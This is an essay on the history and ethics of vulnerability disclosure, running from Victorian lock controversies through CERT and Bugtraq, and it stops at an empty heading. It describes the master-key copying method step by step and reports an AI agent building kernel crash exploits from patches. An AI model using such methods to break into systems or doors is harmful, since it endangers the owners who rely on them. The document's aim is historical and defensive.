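# Full disclosure versus responsible disclosure in software security

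## What happens between finding a software flaw and fixing it

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of sharing information about a security flaw in software or hardware. The finder has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Researchers, software companies and governments have disagreed about this for decades, mostly because the details that help an administrator protect a machine also help an attacker break into it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports between finders and software makers since 1988. Bugtraq, a mailing list on which finders published full details of flaws, opened in 1993. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products. Its 90-day wait before publication became a common norm.

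*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a written or unwritten security policy. This includes programming errors, careless settings and design decisions. The invented example below illustrates the other terms.

### One flaw, from March to September

Larkmail is a mail-server program that forty thousand organisations run on their own machines. For three years it has had a flaw in how it handles attachments. When a message arrives with an attachment, the program copies the file name into a space in memory that holds 256 characters, without checking the name's length. A longer name overwrites the adjacent memory, and an attacker can use a carefully built name to make the server run instructions of their choosing.

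On 2 March a researcher, Ines, notices the missing check. She writes a few lines of code that send a 300-character file name to a copy of Larkmail on her own machine, and the copy crashes. Code that makes use of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Hers is a proof of concept, an exploit whose only purpose is to show that the flaw is real. The forty thousand organisations are as open to attack as they were on 1 March, but now at least one person knows about the flaw. CERT/CC describes discovery as the moment that divides the world into those who know about a vulnerability and those who don't. Ines cannot tell whether any attacker already knows about this one.

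She reports the flaw on 4 March to the vendor, the company that maintains Larkmail, which replies the next day. They agree to an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw secret until a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, is ready. The embargo protects users only as long as nobody leaks the flaw and nobody else finds it. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn that attackers may discover the flaw independently during a long embargo, and that each additional participant makes a leak more likely.

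By 12 March Larkmail's engineers have reproduced the crash and judged it serious. They also see a workaround, a step that reduces the risk without a patch. Administrators can switch off the feature that indexes attachments. But the company cannot tell forty thousand administrators to do that without also telling attackers which feature to examine. It says nothing, and its customers, who have no reason to suspect a problem, stay exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw.

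The patch, two lines that reject any file name over 256 characters, is ready on 20 April. Ines tests it because first attempts at a fix sometimes fail. Project Zero (2019) recalls several patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. Ines and the company then draft their public notices, called advisories, and show them to each other.

On 11 May the company releases the patch, and both advisories appear along with an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. CERT/CC distinguishes a product from its instances. The patch fixes Larkmail the product, but each of the forty thousand copies remains vulnerable until someone installs the update. In this story, half the administrators do so by the end of May and most of the others by September, but a few thousand never do. The patch gap for each server is the time between 11 May and the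 day its administrator installs the update.

If Larkmail had been a hosted service, running only on the company's own computers, the engineers could have installed the fix everywhere on the afternoon of 20 April, before any outsider heard of it. In *What Does Success Mean in CVD?*, CERT/CC ranks the possible orders of events and places highest a fix deployed before the public learns of the flaw. That outcome is hard to reach for software that customers install themselves. As CERT/CC explains in *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle*, the people who have to install the fix must normally first hear that it exists, and no announcement can reach them all without also reaching attackers.

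The embargo could also have ended badly. Suppose that on 1 April a criminal group that had found the same flaw began breaking into Larkmail servers. The flaw would then be a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch when it becomes known or is used in an attack. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* distinguishes several other meanings. Some people reserve the word for flaws that become public before the vendor knows of them, others apply it to any flaw that becomes public before a fix is ready, and the US government uses it for flaws that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. The Larkmail flaw would not qualify under a definition that requires the vendor to be unaware of it, because by 1 April the company had known for four weeks. Either way, CERT/CC treats evidence of attacks as a strong reason to publish sooner. The company would probably announce the workaround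 at once, since secrecy would no longer protect anyone from the people already using the flaw.

Among flaws that reach the public record, the patch usually comes before the details. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed the timelines of 312 vulnerabilities. A fix preceded disclosure in 268 of them (about 86%), and disclosure came first in 19 (about 6%). Seven had no fix. The count cannot include flaws that somebody found and kept secret, so it is a poor guide to how often embargoes fail or never begin.

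### How attackers learn from a patch

Ines may have read Larkmail's code for weeks before she saw the missing check, but on 11 May anyone can find it in an afternoon by comparing the old version with the new one. The only difference is a length check on attachment names, so an attacker can infer that the old version lacks one and that a long name will crash it. The attacker still has to turn the crash into a break-in. The comparison is even easier with open-source software, because the project's public records show the change. For this reason, Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the developers have not marked it as a security fix.

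The comparison can also be automated. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, automatically generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update, though they conceded that their techniques might not work in every case. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, tried something similar on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most cloud servers and Android phones. They gave an AI agent only a security fix. The agent had no internet access and tried to write a program that would trigger the flaw in the kernel as it stood just before the fix. In its best run, it succeeded on 56 of 100 vulnerabilities that people had already shown to be exploitable. The average attempt, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost about four dollars.

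Success in that experiment meant crashing the kernel, which falls short of taking control of it. Even so, a step that once took an expert's time now takes minutes and little money, and the model Pu and colleagues used dates from 2025. In *Policy and Disclosure*, a statement for Project Zero, Silvanovich (2026) goes further and treats the delay between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw as zero, calling this a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave.

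Meanwhile, the fix reaches users slowly. Many products contain code from elsewhere, and each firm that builds on that code has to add the fix to its own product. If a hosting company sells its own edition of Larkmail, its customers can't install the fix on 11 May; they have to wait until the company adds the two new lines to its edition. The patch is public throughout this earlier delay, which Willis, also of Project Zero, calls the "upstream patch gap". For the Linux kernel, Pu and colleagues report that fixes often take dozens of days to reach systems such as Ubuntu and Android, and that developers have overlooked some for more than half a year.

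CISA and its partners advise against silent fixes, in which a vendor tries to avoid the problem by including a fix in a routine update without mentioning it. They cite CERT/CC's observation that users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it repairs. An attacker can still find the change by comparing the old and new versions.

### What a finder can do

Ines chose one course out of several. The table sets out the main ones by who receives the technical details, and when.

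| What the finder does | Who has the details first | When everyone else gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | Nobody new | When someone else finds and publishes the flaw, or notices an attack; perhaps never |
| Sells the flaw | The buyer, and anyone the buyer supplies | When the buyer decides, or when someone catches the exploit in use |
| Tells only the vendor | The vendor | When the vendor decides; some tell only their customers |
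| Tells a coordinator | The coordinator, then the affected vendors | On a date the coordinator sets or negotiates |
| Publishes after a delay | The vendor | On a date agreed with the vendor or announced in the report |
| Publishes at once | Everyone, attackers included | Immediately |

Someone who finds a flaw can have respectable reasons to say nothing about it. CERT/CC treats saying nothing as the first choice any finder faces and lists ordinary reasons for it: the finder is busy, the product is at the end of its life, or someone else is responsible for the code. Its *Disclosure Choices* adds a strategic reason, the hope that attackers will never discover a flaw nobody mentions. It is hard to say whether this usually works because, as CERT/CC points out, the outcomes of secrecy are themselves hidden.

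A finder can sell a flaw to the vendor or to a broker. Many vendors run bug bounties, which pay finders for reporting flaws to them. Brokers resell flaws to governments and other customers who intend to use them. Those customers want the flaws to stay unpatched, so they pay partly for the finder not to tell the vendor.

If Ines tells only the vendor and sets no deadline, the vendor decides what happens next. It may patch the flaw and publish it, warn its customers privately, or do neither. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls this arrangement direct disclosure and says it was historically common and may still be. Private warnings can work when a vendor knows every customer, but CERT/CC considers them impractical for widely used or open-source software.

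A coordinator is a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors. It is most useful when a vendor does not answer, or when the same faulty component is in a dozen companies' products and the finder cannot list them all. A coordinator may also set a date for making the flaw public. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, the centre generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor. It will negotiate that date, and may publish earlier if it sees significant evidence of attacks.

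In the Larkmail case, publication followed a delay. Reporting a flaw privately and then publishing it on an agreed or announced date is now called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD); an older name, responsible disclosure, is disputed. CERT/CC gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range and recommends treating any such figure as a starting point for negotiation. Some finders instead announce a disclosure deadline in their report and keep to it whether or not a patch is ready.

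Finders can tell the public something about a flaw before it is fixed. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, product, filing date and deadline for each pending report, but no technical details. One entry records a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. A finder can also publish enough detail for users to apply a workaround but withhold the proof of concept, to slow down anyone trying to build an exploit.

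Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw, usually with a proof of concept, and with little or no warning to the vendor. Full disclosure on 2 March would have put all forty thousand organisations at risk from anyone able to follow Ines's notes. It would also have warned their administrators ten weeks earlier, so that they could switch off attachment indexing. CERT/CC reports that supporters favour full disclosure because customers can defend themselves, press the vendor and choose their next product with better information, and because other researchers can check the finding.

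### Where the positions divide

Much of the disagreement over these options concerns questions that the Larkmail story leaves open, such as whether the company would have finished its patch by 20 April if it had not expected Ines to publish. Project Zero says that for over a decade its researchers let vendors choose the date, and that many fixes took more than six months while some never came. CERT/CC, which has dealt with vendors for longer, finds that in traditional computing most vendors and researchers have settled into a reasonable pace. Both are describing their own experience, and a vendor that works quickly today may do so because it has learned to expect deadlines.

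Whether the embargo did more good than harm depends on how often attackers rediscover a flaw independently, as the criminal group of 1 April did. If this is rare, the embargo kept forty thousand organisations safe for ten weeks with almost no downside, but if it is common, the embargo left them open to attack and unable to use a workaround the vendor already had. Project Zero admits that it cannot know for certain when an attacker already has a flaw it reports, though it believes this happens regularly enough to matter. Silvanovich argues that AI tools have made it more likely.

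People who agree on both of those points can still disagree about who should set the date. The vendor knows how long a sound patch takes to write and test, but it also has an interest in delay. The finder has no such interest but may know little about the vendor's other obligations. The administrators whose systems would be broken into seldom have a say. CERT/CC's diagram of the process marks them as only "sometimes included".

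All of this assumes that a patch will eventually exist. If the company behind Larkmail had gone bankrupt in January, Ines would have had nobody to report the flaw to and no patch to wait for before publishing. CERT/CC calls a flaw that is likely to stay unpatched indefinitely a "forever day". It notes that a coordinator may decide to publish anyway, because administrators can't respond to a flaw they haven't heard of, even if their only options are to retire the affected servers or disconnect them from the network. Publication would also inform attackers, who could exploit any server whose owner missed the news for as long as it ran.

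## The argument over secrecy, from Victorian locks to computers

Locksmiths argued about whether to publish weaknesses in locks long before software existed. Their disputes apply well to software, partly because both sides put their reasons in print and partly because a weak lock stays weak until somebody pays to replace it.

### The lock controversy of 1851

In 1851 the British public believed that two makes of lock were practically impossible to pick. Jeremiah Chubb's detector lock, introduced in 1818, opened when the key raised each of a row of levers to its own height. If a picker raised one too high, a spring caught it and jammed the lock, leaving the owner evidence of tampering. Joseph Bramah's lock, patented in 1787, had a tubular key that pushed a ring of sliders to different depths. The version with eighteen sliders had more than 470 million possible settings, according to Kastner's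 history *National Insecurity* (2006). Bramah's firm kept a padlock in its Piccadilly window and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that opened it.

Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, came to London for the Great Exhibition to promote his New York employers' lock, which he did by opening British ones. On 22 July, before eleven witnesses, he opened a six-tumbler Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster within 25 minutes and relocked it in seven. The Bramah padlock took him 51 hours over sixteen days in July and August.

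Hobbs and Dodd's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) explains the method. Hobbs hung a weight from a lever to keep a steady pull on the bolt, which made one tumbler bind harder than the rest. He gently raised that tumbler until it moved freely and another one bound, then repeated the process until the bolt slid back. Since he never raised a tumbler too far, the detector never caught. On the Bramah lock, he felt for each slider's notch with a needle and marked its position on a strip of brass so that he could start each morning where he had left off. The lock's 470 million settings were a defence against someone trying them one after another, but Hobbs could find the right position of each part separately.

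Critics of the Chubb trial said that Hobbs had picked an ordinary lock, not one prepared for a challenge. Bramah & Co. paid the 200 guineas under protest. They complained that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and that he had screwed apparatus to the boards around the padlock, which a burglar could not do to an iron door without discovery. The padlock was also about forty years old, with iron sliders where newer ones had steel. The Exhibition's jury on locks questioned whether picking a lock under conditions that hardly ever arise proves it insecure. That objection is fair for the padlock, which Hobbs worked on undisturbed for 51 hours, but much weaker for the strong-room lock, which he picked in 25 minutes.

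Both firms changed their locks. Chubb cut notches into the tumblers so that steady pressure on the bolt would jam them. It also bought the patent on a revolving barrel and curtain that closed the keyhole behind any tool. Bramah & Co. put the padlock back in the window with their current parts and, in their words, "some trifling change suggested by the recent trial". Hobbs patented his own locks and opened a business in the City of London. The treatise presents Chubb's new designs as a doubtful improvement, but Hobbs, by then a competitor of Chubb, had corrected its proofs.

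### Whether the rogues already knew

Charles Tomlinson, who edited the treatise, wanted it to expose the defects of English locks so that inventors would fix them. Its first chapter answers people who feared that open discussion of lock-picking would teach dishonesty. Rogues, it replies, "know already much more than we can teach them", so silence keeps only honest owners ignorant. It draws a comparison with newspaper reports on watered-down milk in London, which taught customers to be careful but described tricks the milkmen already knew.

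Burglars could have learned how to pick Bramah locks before Hobbs, but it isn't clear that they did. A generation earlier, an advertiser in the newspapers had offered to pick the locks for people who had lost their keys, and a lecture at the Royal Institution and an article in the *Encyclopædia Britannica* later described how to do it. According to a paper by a Mr Chubb that the treatise quotes, professional burglars watched the house, bribed a servant, took impressions and had false keys made, and they gave up the job if the locks seemed too good. *Fraser's Magazine* complained in 1852 that very few people had known the picking method until Hobbs taught it to every lock-picker in England who had the tools and dexterity to use it.

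The treatise also makes an exception to its own rule. Its description of a new lock by Edmund Denison mentions that a dexterous thief with occasional access to the open lock might work out a false key, by a method that "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish". This method was presumably thought to be unknown to rogues. Denison would explain the remedy privately to manufacturers.

The book also argues that publicizing a flaw pushes the manufacturer to fix it, a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on what burglars knew. The advertisement threatened Bramah's sales, and within weeks an employee named Russell had devised false notches, shallow cuts in the sliders that mislead anyone feeling for the real ones. Public embarrassment led to a better lock whether or not any thieves had read the newspaper, but it didn't help customers who kept the old one.

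### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist teaching in Paris, published a study of military ciphers that listed six requirements for a good one. The second is that the system must not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Cryptographers usually restate this as the principle that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. An army's cipher is hard to keep secret because many clerks and officers have to know how it works, and sooner or later the enemy will capture a machine or a manual. An army can change a key overnight, but replacing the whole system and retraining everyone who uses it takes much longer.

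"Security through obscurity" is the dismissive name for designing a system that is safe only as long as attackers don't know how it works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers shouldn't rely on that secrecy, but they don't have to publish anything. The principle also doesn't imply that secrecy never protects anyone.

Kerckhoffs's principle does not tell the finder of a flaw when to publish. A flaw in a system already in use means that the system has failed Kerckhoffs's test, since someone who understands it can get in without the key. The designer should have done better, and the next version should be different. But people are still using the current version, and whether they are better off if everyone hears of the flaw depends on who already knows, who would learn, and what the system's owners could do about it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, the Larkmail mail server should have been safe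 even from attackers who had read all its code. Ines could agree with that and still not know whether to publish on 2 March or 11 May. Until the patch came out, most customers were protected only by attackers' ignorance of the flaw, which nobody could measure, or restore once it was lost.

### The master key

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, brought the two traditions together in *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), which appeared in a journal the following year. He took the idea that only keys should need to be secret and applied it to the locks in offices and dormitories. Many such buildings use master keying, in which each door has its own key and one master key opens every door.

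In these locks, a key raises a row of pins, and the lock turns when every pin sits at a permitted height. Master keying gives each pin two permitted heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. The weakness is that the pins work independently. Suppose a tenant's key has five notches, all cut to depth 1 on a scale of 1 to 4, and the master key is cut to depth 4 throughout. A key cut 4-1-1-1-1 will also open the tenant's door. The tenant can therefore copy the key, file the copy's first notch one step deeper at a time, and try it in the door after each step. When it turns at depth 4, the tenant knows the depth of the master key's first notch. Finding all five depths this way takes at most 15 tries, compared with up to 1,024 if the tenant tried every possible key. In general, a lock with *P* pins and *D* depths takes at most *P*(*D* − 1) tries instead of *D* to the power *P*. Hobbs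 had opened the Bramah padlock in much the same way, one slider at a time.

Blaze tried the attack on working installations with locks from five manufacturers and got the master key every time, usually within minutes. The blanks cost at most about two dollars, and the attack leaves no trace. According to the Associated Press's *Now everybody knows* (2003), Marc Weber Tobias, who writes about lock security, gave a fifteen-year-old the instructions, a file and some blank keys, and the teenager made a master key in 15 minutes.

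Blaze (2003) explains in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that before publishing, he quietly circulated the details among lock, police and security specialists. After seeing signs that the details had reached the underground, he concluded that the secret was lost and that a public warning would do more good than harm. Schwartz (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, a report for *The New York Times*, adds that a review copy of the paper had leaked onto the internet.

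In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) describes days of angry letters from locksmiths, most of which argued both that everybody already knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. He calls this self-cancelling, which seems a little unfair, because "everybody" meant the trade. Lloyd Seliber, who trained locksmiths for the lock company Schlage, told Schwartz that the weakness was 150 years old and that he taught the technique in his classes. Locksmiths considered such methods restricted knowledge, and an outsider had now revealed this one to people outside the trade. Blaze quotes an old manual on opening safes that asked readers to destroy the book once they were proficient, to protect the craft.

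There was a serious argument behind the anger. If hardly anyone is going to fix a weakness, publishing it may mainly help more people exploit it. Fixing this one means changing locks door by door across a building, and owners rarely want to pay. Seliber said that locks with harder-to-copy keys would add only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of each door, and that builders often turned them down. Even Tobias, who thought the problem serious, expected most owners to leave their locks alone. Sassaman (2003), in a reply to *Master Key Copying Revealed*, added that the lock is seldom the easiest way in. He had once used a coat hanger, a credit card and a penknife to enter a Silicon Valley site that had a hand scanner and good lock cylinders. Years later, Blaze conceded that keeping quiet "kind of worked" for about a century, though he still rejected the argument against publishing and regretted nothing.

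Seliber estimated that about 20,000 people a year learned the master-key technique in training. Several of Blaze's acquaintances had worked out part of it and made master keys to their college dormitories, and he later found a similar method in a 1987 message to a private mailing list. But security managers did not know about it, according to Tobias. Some owners did learn of it from locksmiths who stood to gain. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, recalls that working out a hotel's master key and explaining the problem to the management could win a contract to replace every lock.

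Blaze thinks this ignorance was harmful. Designs that resist the attack existed, including one with a separate ring for the master key, but they faded from the market because customers had no reason to ask for them. Seliber's thrifty builders are evidence against this view, although it isn't clear that anyone had told them what a tenant could do with a file. Neither side produced a count of burglaries by this method, before publication or after.

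### When secrecy helps the defender

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tries to explain in general terms when each side is right. He starts with two slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from computer experts and "loose lips sink ships" from the military, and argues that they apply under different conditions. Secrecy helps a defender most when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and can't easily pass on what they learn. Disclosure helps most when outsiders can find faults or suggest repairs, and the defender can act on what they say.

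Secrecy helps defend a minefield. A soldier who crosses it usually gets one attempt, and a mine that explodes reveals only its own position. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) summarise Swire's point that the army that laid the mines has little to learn from outsiders. Publishing the map would give the enemy a safe route and the defenders almost nothing. The secrecy still weakens with use, because once one column has got through, the next can follow its tracks.

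Hiding how widely sold software works achieves little. An attacker can buy a copy and attack it at home ten thousand times, learning from each crash, without the vendor or any other customer noticing. An exploit that works on one copy will generally work on the others and is easy to share. If the details are public, thousands of outside programmers might spot a flaw and suggest a repair.

This is a stronger argument for open designs than for publishing a particular flaw on the day someone finds it. An embargo can give the vendor time to write a patch, as long as attackers don't rediscover the flaw first. Byrden (2004), in a reply to Swire's paper, objected that Swire wrote as if disclosure had to cover every detail, which its supporters don't propose. *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, points out that Swire's factors take only the values "high" and "low". The model can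 therefore distinguish a minefield from a mail server, but it can't be used to choose between a 30-day and a 90-day embargo.

Dave Aitel, of the security firm Immunity, rejected the comparison between computer and physical security. He wrote that you know if someone stole your chair today, but not if someone hacked you. Detection matters, because defenders can't learn from attacks they can't see. But it doesn't neatly separate computers from physical things, since nobody can tell that a tenant has made a master key either.

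Master-keyed locks don't fit neatly into either of Swire's two cases. An attacker can make dozens of unnoticed attempts on a door he is entitled to open, and he learns from each one, so secrecy offers weak protection. But a landlord who hears of the problem faces a large bill and may do nothing. Publication most helps individual tenants, whom the locksmiths' argument left out. When Blaze finds that a friend lives in a building with master keys, he makes them replace their lock with one that only a single key opens.

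## The case for full disclosure, from CERT to Bugtraq

Like the locksmiths, the people who ran the early internet mostly discussed weaknesses among themselves. Few expected an attack until 2 November 1988, when a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). Morris had meant it as a harmless experiment, but it kept infected machines too busy to do their normal work. One of the flaws it used was an unchecked copy into memory, like Larkmail's, in a program that reported who was logged in.

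An argument about secrecy began within days. The National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, asked Purdue University to remove its copies and analysis of the worm from a file that outsiders could access, and Purdue agreed. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue computer scientist, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Purdue Agrees to Withhold Details of 'Virus' Program* that someone with the code might build a more dangerous worm, but that administrators wanted to see it to be sure they had closed every hole. He thought efforts to control the code would fail because hundreds of copies were already in circulation.

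### How CERT handled a report

DARPA, the defence research agency that sponsored the internet, wanted a permanent team for the next emergency. On 14 November its deputy director for research ran into the head of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the two agreed to set one up. DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, now CERT/CC, on 6 December. According to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), the first call came that night, and by the end of the week the team had four part-time staff. Its main job was to be a trusted contact that anyone could reach at any hour. DARPA (1988) also made it a focal point for finding and repairing vulnerabilities.

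Spafford, who never worked for CERT but knew it well, described how it handled vulnerability reports in *FIRST and CERT* (1994) and *Bashing response teams* (1996). CERT passed a report to the vendors and waited. If a vendor did nothing, CERT could only keep pestering it. When patches were ready, CERT published an advisory that named the faulty program and listed the patches, but left out how the flaw worked. CERT usually had no access to vendors' source code, so it could not write patches itself, and it could be sued for bad advice. It had no general deadline for publishing until October 2000, when it adopted one of 45 days, according to Route Fifty's *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days* (2000).

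Administrators complained most about the missing details. Perry Metzger, who ran systems for a large brokerage, phoned CERT during a scare over sendmail, the program that carried much of the internet's mail. He had to decide whether to stop work that depended on the internet, so he asked whether an attacker could get in without a direct connection and whether removing one component would close the hole. Each time, CERT answered, "We can't tell you." He eventually got help from friends and from contacts at Sun, his vendor. Spafford declined to defend CERT's conduct in that case, though he added that "can't" may have meant that the staff didn't know. Corey (1994) complained in *Pro Disclosure* that if an advisory didn't list your version of a program, you couldn't tell whether you were at risk.

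Others complained about how long CERT took to warn the public. Barry Shein told CERT on 10 July 1993 that intruders were recording passwords as they crossed the network. CERT issued its public warning on 3 February 1994. In between, intruders used the same method on Panix, a New York internet provider, which announced the break-in against CERT's advice. John Hawkinson of Panix recalled a flood of messages from administrators with the same trouble. Matthew Gream put CERT's delay at about 18 months and called it gross negligence. According to USENIX's *CERT advisories*, however, the evidence had grown within a week from a few isolated reports to signs of tens of thousands of compromised systems. CERT may therefore have known of the method for months without knowing how far it would spread, though an early warning would have helped in either case.

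Some reports had no effect. On 1 June 1994 Liudvikas Bukys, of the University of Rochester, told Sun and CERT about a flaw in a program that sends automatic holiday replies, and suggested alerting every Unix vendor. Three years later, after another group had published the same flaw, he wrote in *SNI-18 pre-discovered in June 1994* (1997) that nobody had alerted them.

### Closed lists

Administrators who wanted technical details could try to join a private mailing list such as Core or Security Digest. Security Digest, the best known, was usually called Zardoz. Neil Gorsuch ran it from 1989 to 1991 and checked that applicants really administered systems.

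The archive of such a list was worth stealing because it was a collection of working attacks. Suelette Dreyfus's book *Underground* (1997) tells how two Australian hackers, Electron and Phoenix, hunted down the Zardoz archive and obtained it. In 1994 Oliver Friedrichs thought that most secret flaws leaked because an attacker broke into the machine of the researcher who had found them, or because the researcher told the wrong person. According to eWeek's *Linux Security Mailing List Infiltrated, Crippled by Hackers* (2011), an intruder in 2011 could read all the mail on Vendor Sec, a private list for distributors of open-source systems, and the list then shut down.

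### Bugtraq

Later accounts disagree about who started Bugtraq and when, but messages from the time point to Scott Chasin in November 1993. Goerzen and Coleman date the launch to 5 November in *From subversives to CEOs*, a short version of their 2022 history *Wearing Many Hats*. The oldest messages in its archive are from 16 November. In February 1994, Hawkinson credited Chasin with starting the list, and Chasin called it "the list I created" in *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994). Elias Levy, the moderator most people associate with Bugtraq, took over in 1996.

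The first thread in Bugtraq's public archive is about a CERT advisory. After Peter Shipley posted about it, a reader at the University of Florida thanked him for giving exactly the information the reader wanted "without a bunch of legal noise". Bugtraq's charter called for detailed discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. Anyone could subscribe, but Chasin banned posting passwords, credit card numbers and copyrighted source code.

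By October 1994 Bugtraq had about 2,000 members and, in Chasin's view, far too much chatter. He began approving messages individually in June 1995. Levy, writing as Aleph One, kept the charter when he took over in May 1996. His guidelines, in *BUGTRAQ IS BACK* (1996), explicitly welcomed exploit programs alongside patches and workarounds.

With moderation, one person could again hold back a report. Bugtraq later moved to SecurityFocus, a company Levy had helped found. In July 2002 the security firm Symantec agreed to buy SecurityFocus, and that same month Len Rose and John Cartwright opened a lightly moderated alternative to Bugtraq called Full-Disclosure.

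### What publication was supposed to achieve

The case for full disclosure combined several claims, and they don't all require the same amount of publicity.

The most practical argument for full disclosure was that administrators need details to protect themselves. A contributor who signed himself der Mouse (1994) wrote in *full disclosure* that he ran one system that its users supported themselves and another that was still on an old release because there was no money to upgrade it. "I am my own vendor," he wrote. Nobody was going to send him a patch, so he needed to know enough to recognise the flaw and repair it himself. Corey liked advisories that explained how to reproduce a flaw, because he could test his own machine and perhaps fix a program he would otherwise have had to switch off. This argument would hold even if every vendor fixed flaws promptly. It applies best to experts, though.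 The many administrators who, as Spafford pointed out, had less than a year's experience with Unix needed a finished patch.

A second claim was that a working exploit ends a vendor's denials. Karl Strickland of 8LGM, a British group that published advisories, recalled several lengthy discussions with Sun, mostly to convince it that a problem existed. A demonstration can also persuade an administrator's own employer. McClure and Scambray (2000), in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*, compared telling a manager that the company is insecure with showing him his own cracked password. But both kinds of demonstration can be done privately. The finder needs to publish an exploit only if the vendor dismisses a private demonstration, and even publication may not end the denials. In 1997 Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft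 replied that this was not a security flaw because the tool needed administrator access.

Advocates also argued that publicity forces vendors to write patches. In der Mouse's experience, vendors did nothing until enough customers complained, whereas full details brought fixes from users all over the internet. In November 1994, 8LGM refused to delay advisories about flaws in SCO's version of Unix. Bela Lubkin, an SCO engineer, thought this extremely rude, but he conceded that SCO had had more than enough time and had not really started on the patches until 8LGM said it would publish. Patches appeared in less than a week, according to Klaus (1994). Richard Huddleston cited Lubkin's message as evidence for disclosure, but acknowledged that other parts of it showed that the threat of publication had rushed out bad patches. Spafford wanted stronger evidence. Vendors' staff had told him that publication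 sometimes produced quicker fixes, but with less testing.

Critics also complained that secrecy favours insiders. Bob Manson, in a message that Bill Nickless quoted with approval, asked who decides who is "eleeet" enough to receive the full details. Metzger had offered to prove that he was trustworthy, but CERT had no procedure for this. FIRST, the international forum for response teams, required newcomers to be nominated by an existing member and approved by at least two-thirds of its steering committee. That made sense for teams that had to trust one another with live cases, but ordinary administrators had no way to join. Attackers also shared information within an inner circle. Brian Martin, in USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), compared unpublished exploits to currency among hackers and wrote that some circulated for up to a year before becoming public.

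Finally, publishing flaws was supposed to teach programmers what to avoid. Many Unix systems shared old code, so explaining one vendor's mistake could help another find it in its own product. Levy's 1996 article "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit" explained step by step how an attacker can use an unchecked copy to take control of a machine, and it became a standard introduction for both attackers and defenders. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, made public discussion of flaws part of their work. Publication taught programmers who looked for such lessons, but others were still making unchecked copies when Levy wrote, even though researchers had explained the one that let in the Morris worm soon after that attack.

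### Paul Vixie's defence of CERT

On 30 April 1994 Paul Vixie, a programmer who maintained widely used internet software, answered CERT's critics on Bugtraq. He wrote that an attacker usually finds a hole and many others use it before a defender notices and tells CERT. CERT tells the vendors, some of which write patches while others ignore it. CERT then announces that the hole exists and says where to get the patches. The remaining attackers learn of the hole and use it, and eventually the defenders work out what the hole was.

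Vixie, too, wanted defenders to understand the hole sooner, but he saw no way to inform enough of them without also informing attackers. He therefore thought CERT's approach did the least harm, and he invited anyone with a better one to propose it.

Bennett Todd replied within hours that he agreed with the timeline but had no interest in it after the second step. Once many attackers were using a hole, he wanted the details public so that far more people could work on fixes. He called withholding the details from administrators at that point "seriously irresponsible", and as he remembered it, this was why Bugtraq had started. Two days later, der Mouse suggested a smaller change, that CERT at least announce immediately that a named program had a hole and that vendors were working on it. Project Zero does much the same today for its pending reports.

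Todd's argument was stronger, but only for holes already under attack, the only kind in Vixie's timeline. If only the finder knows about a flaw, publishing it creates new attackers. Advocates tended to doubt that such flaws were common, and der Mouse wrote that November that he had never heard anyone claim that secrecy hampered attackers even mildly. Spafford had come close to claiming it on the same list in May, when he wrote that attackers don't always know about a flaw before it is announced, and that a response team can't be certain whether they do in a particular case.

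Many self-described supporters of full disclosure would still have told the vendor first. In November 1994, John DiMarco proposed delaying the announcement of a flaw until there was a patch and leaving out instructions for exploiting it. Pat Myrto replied that he and many others had always advocated a stepwise approach, starting with the vendor.

### From hackers to paid professionals

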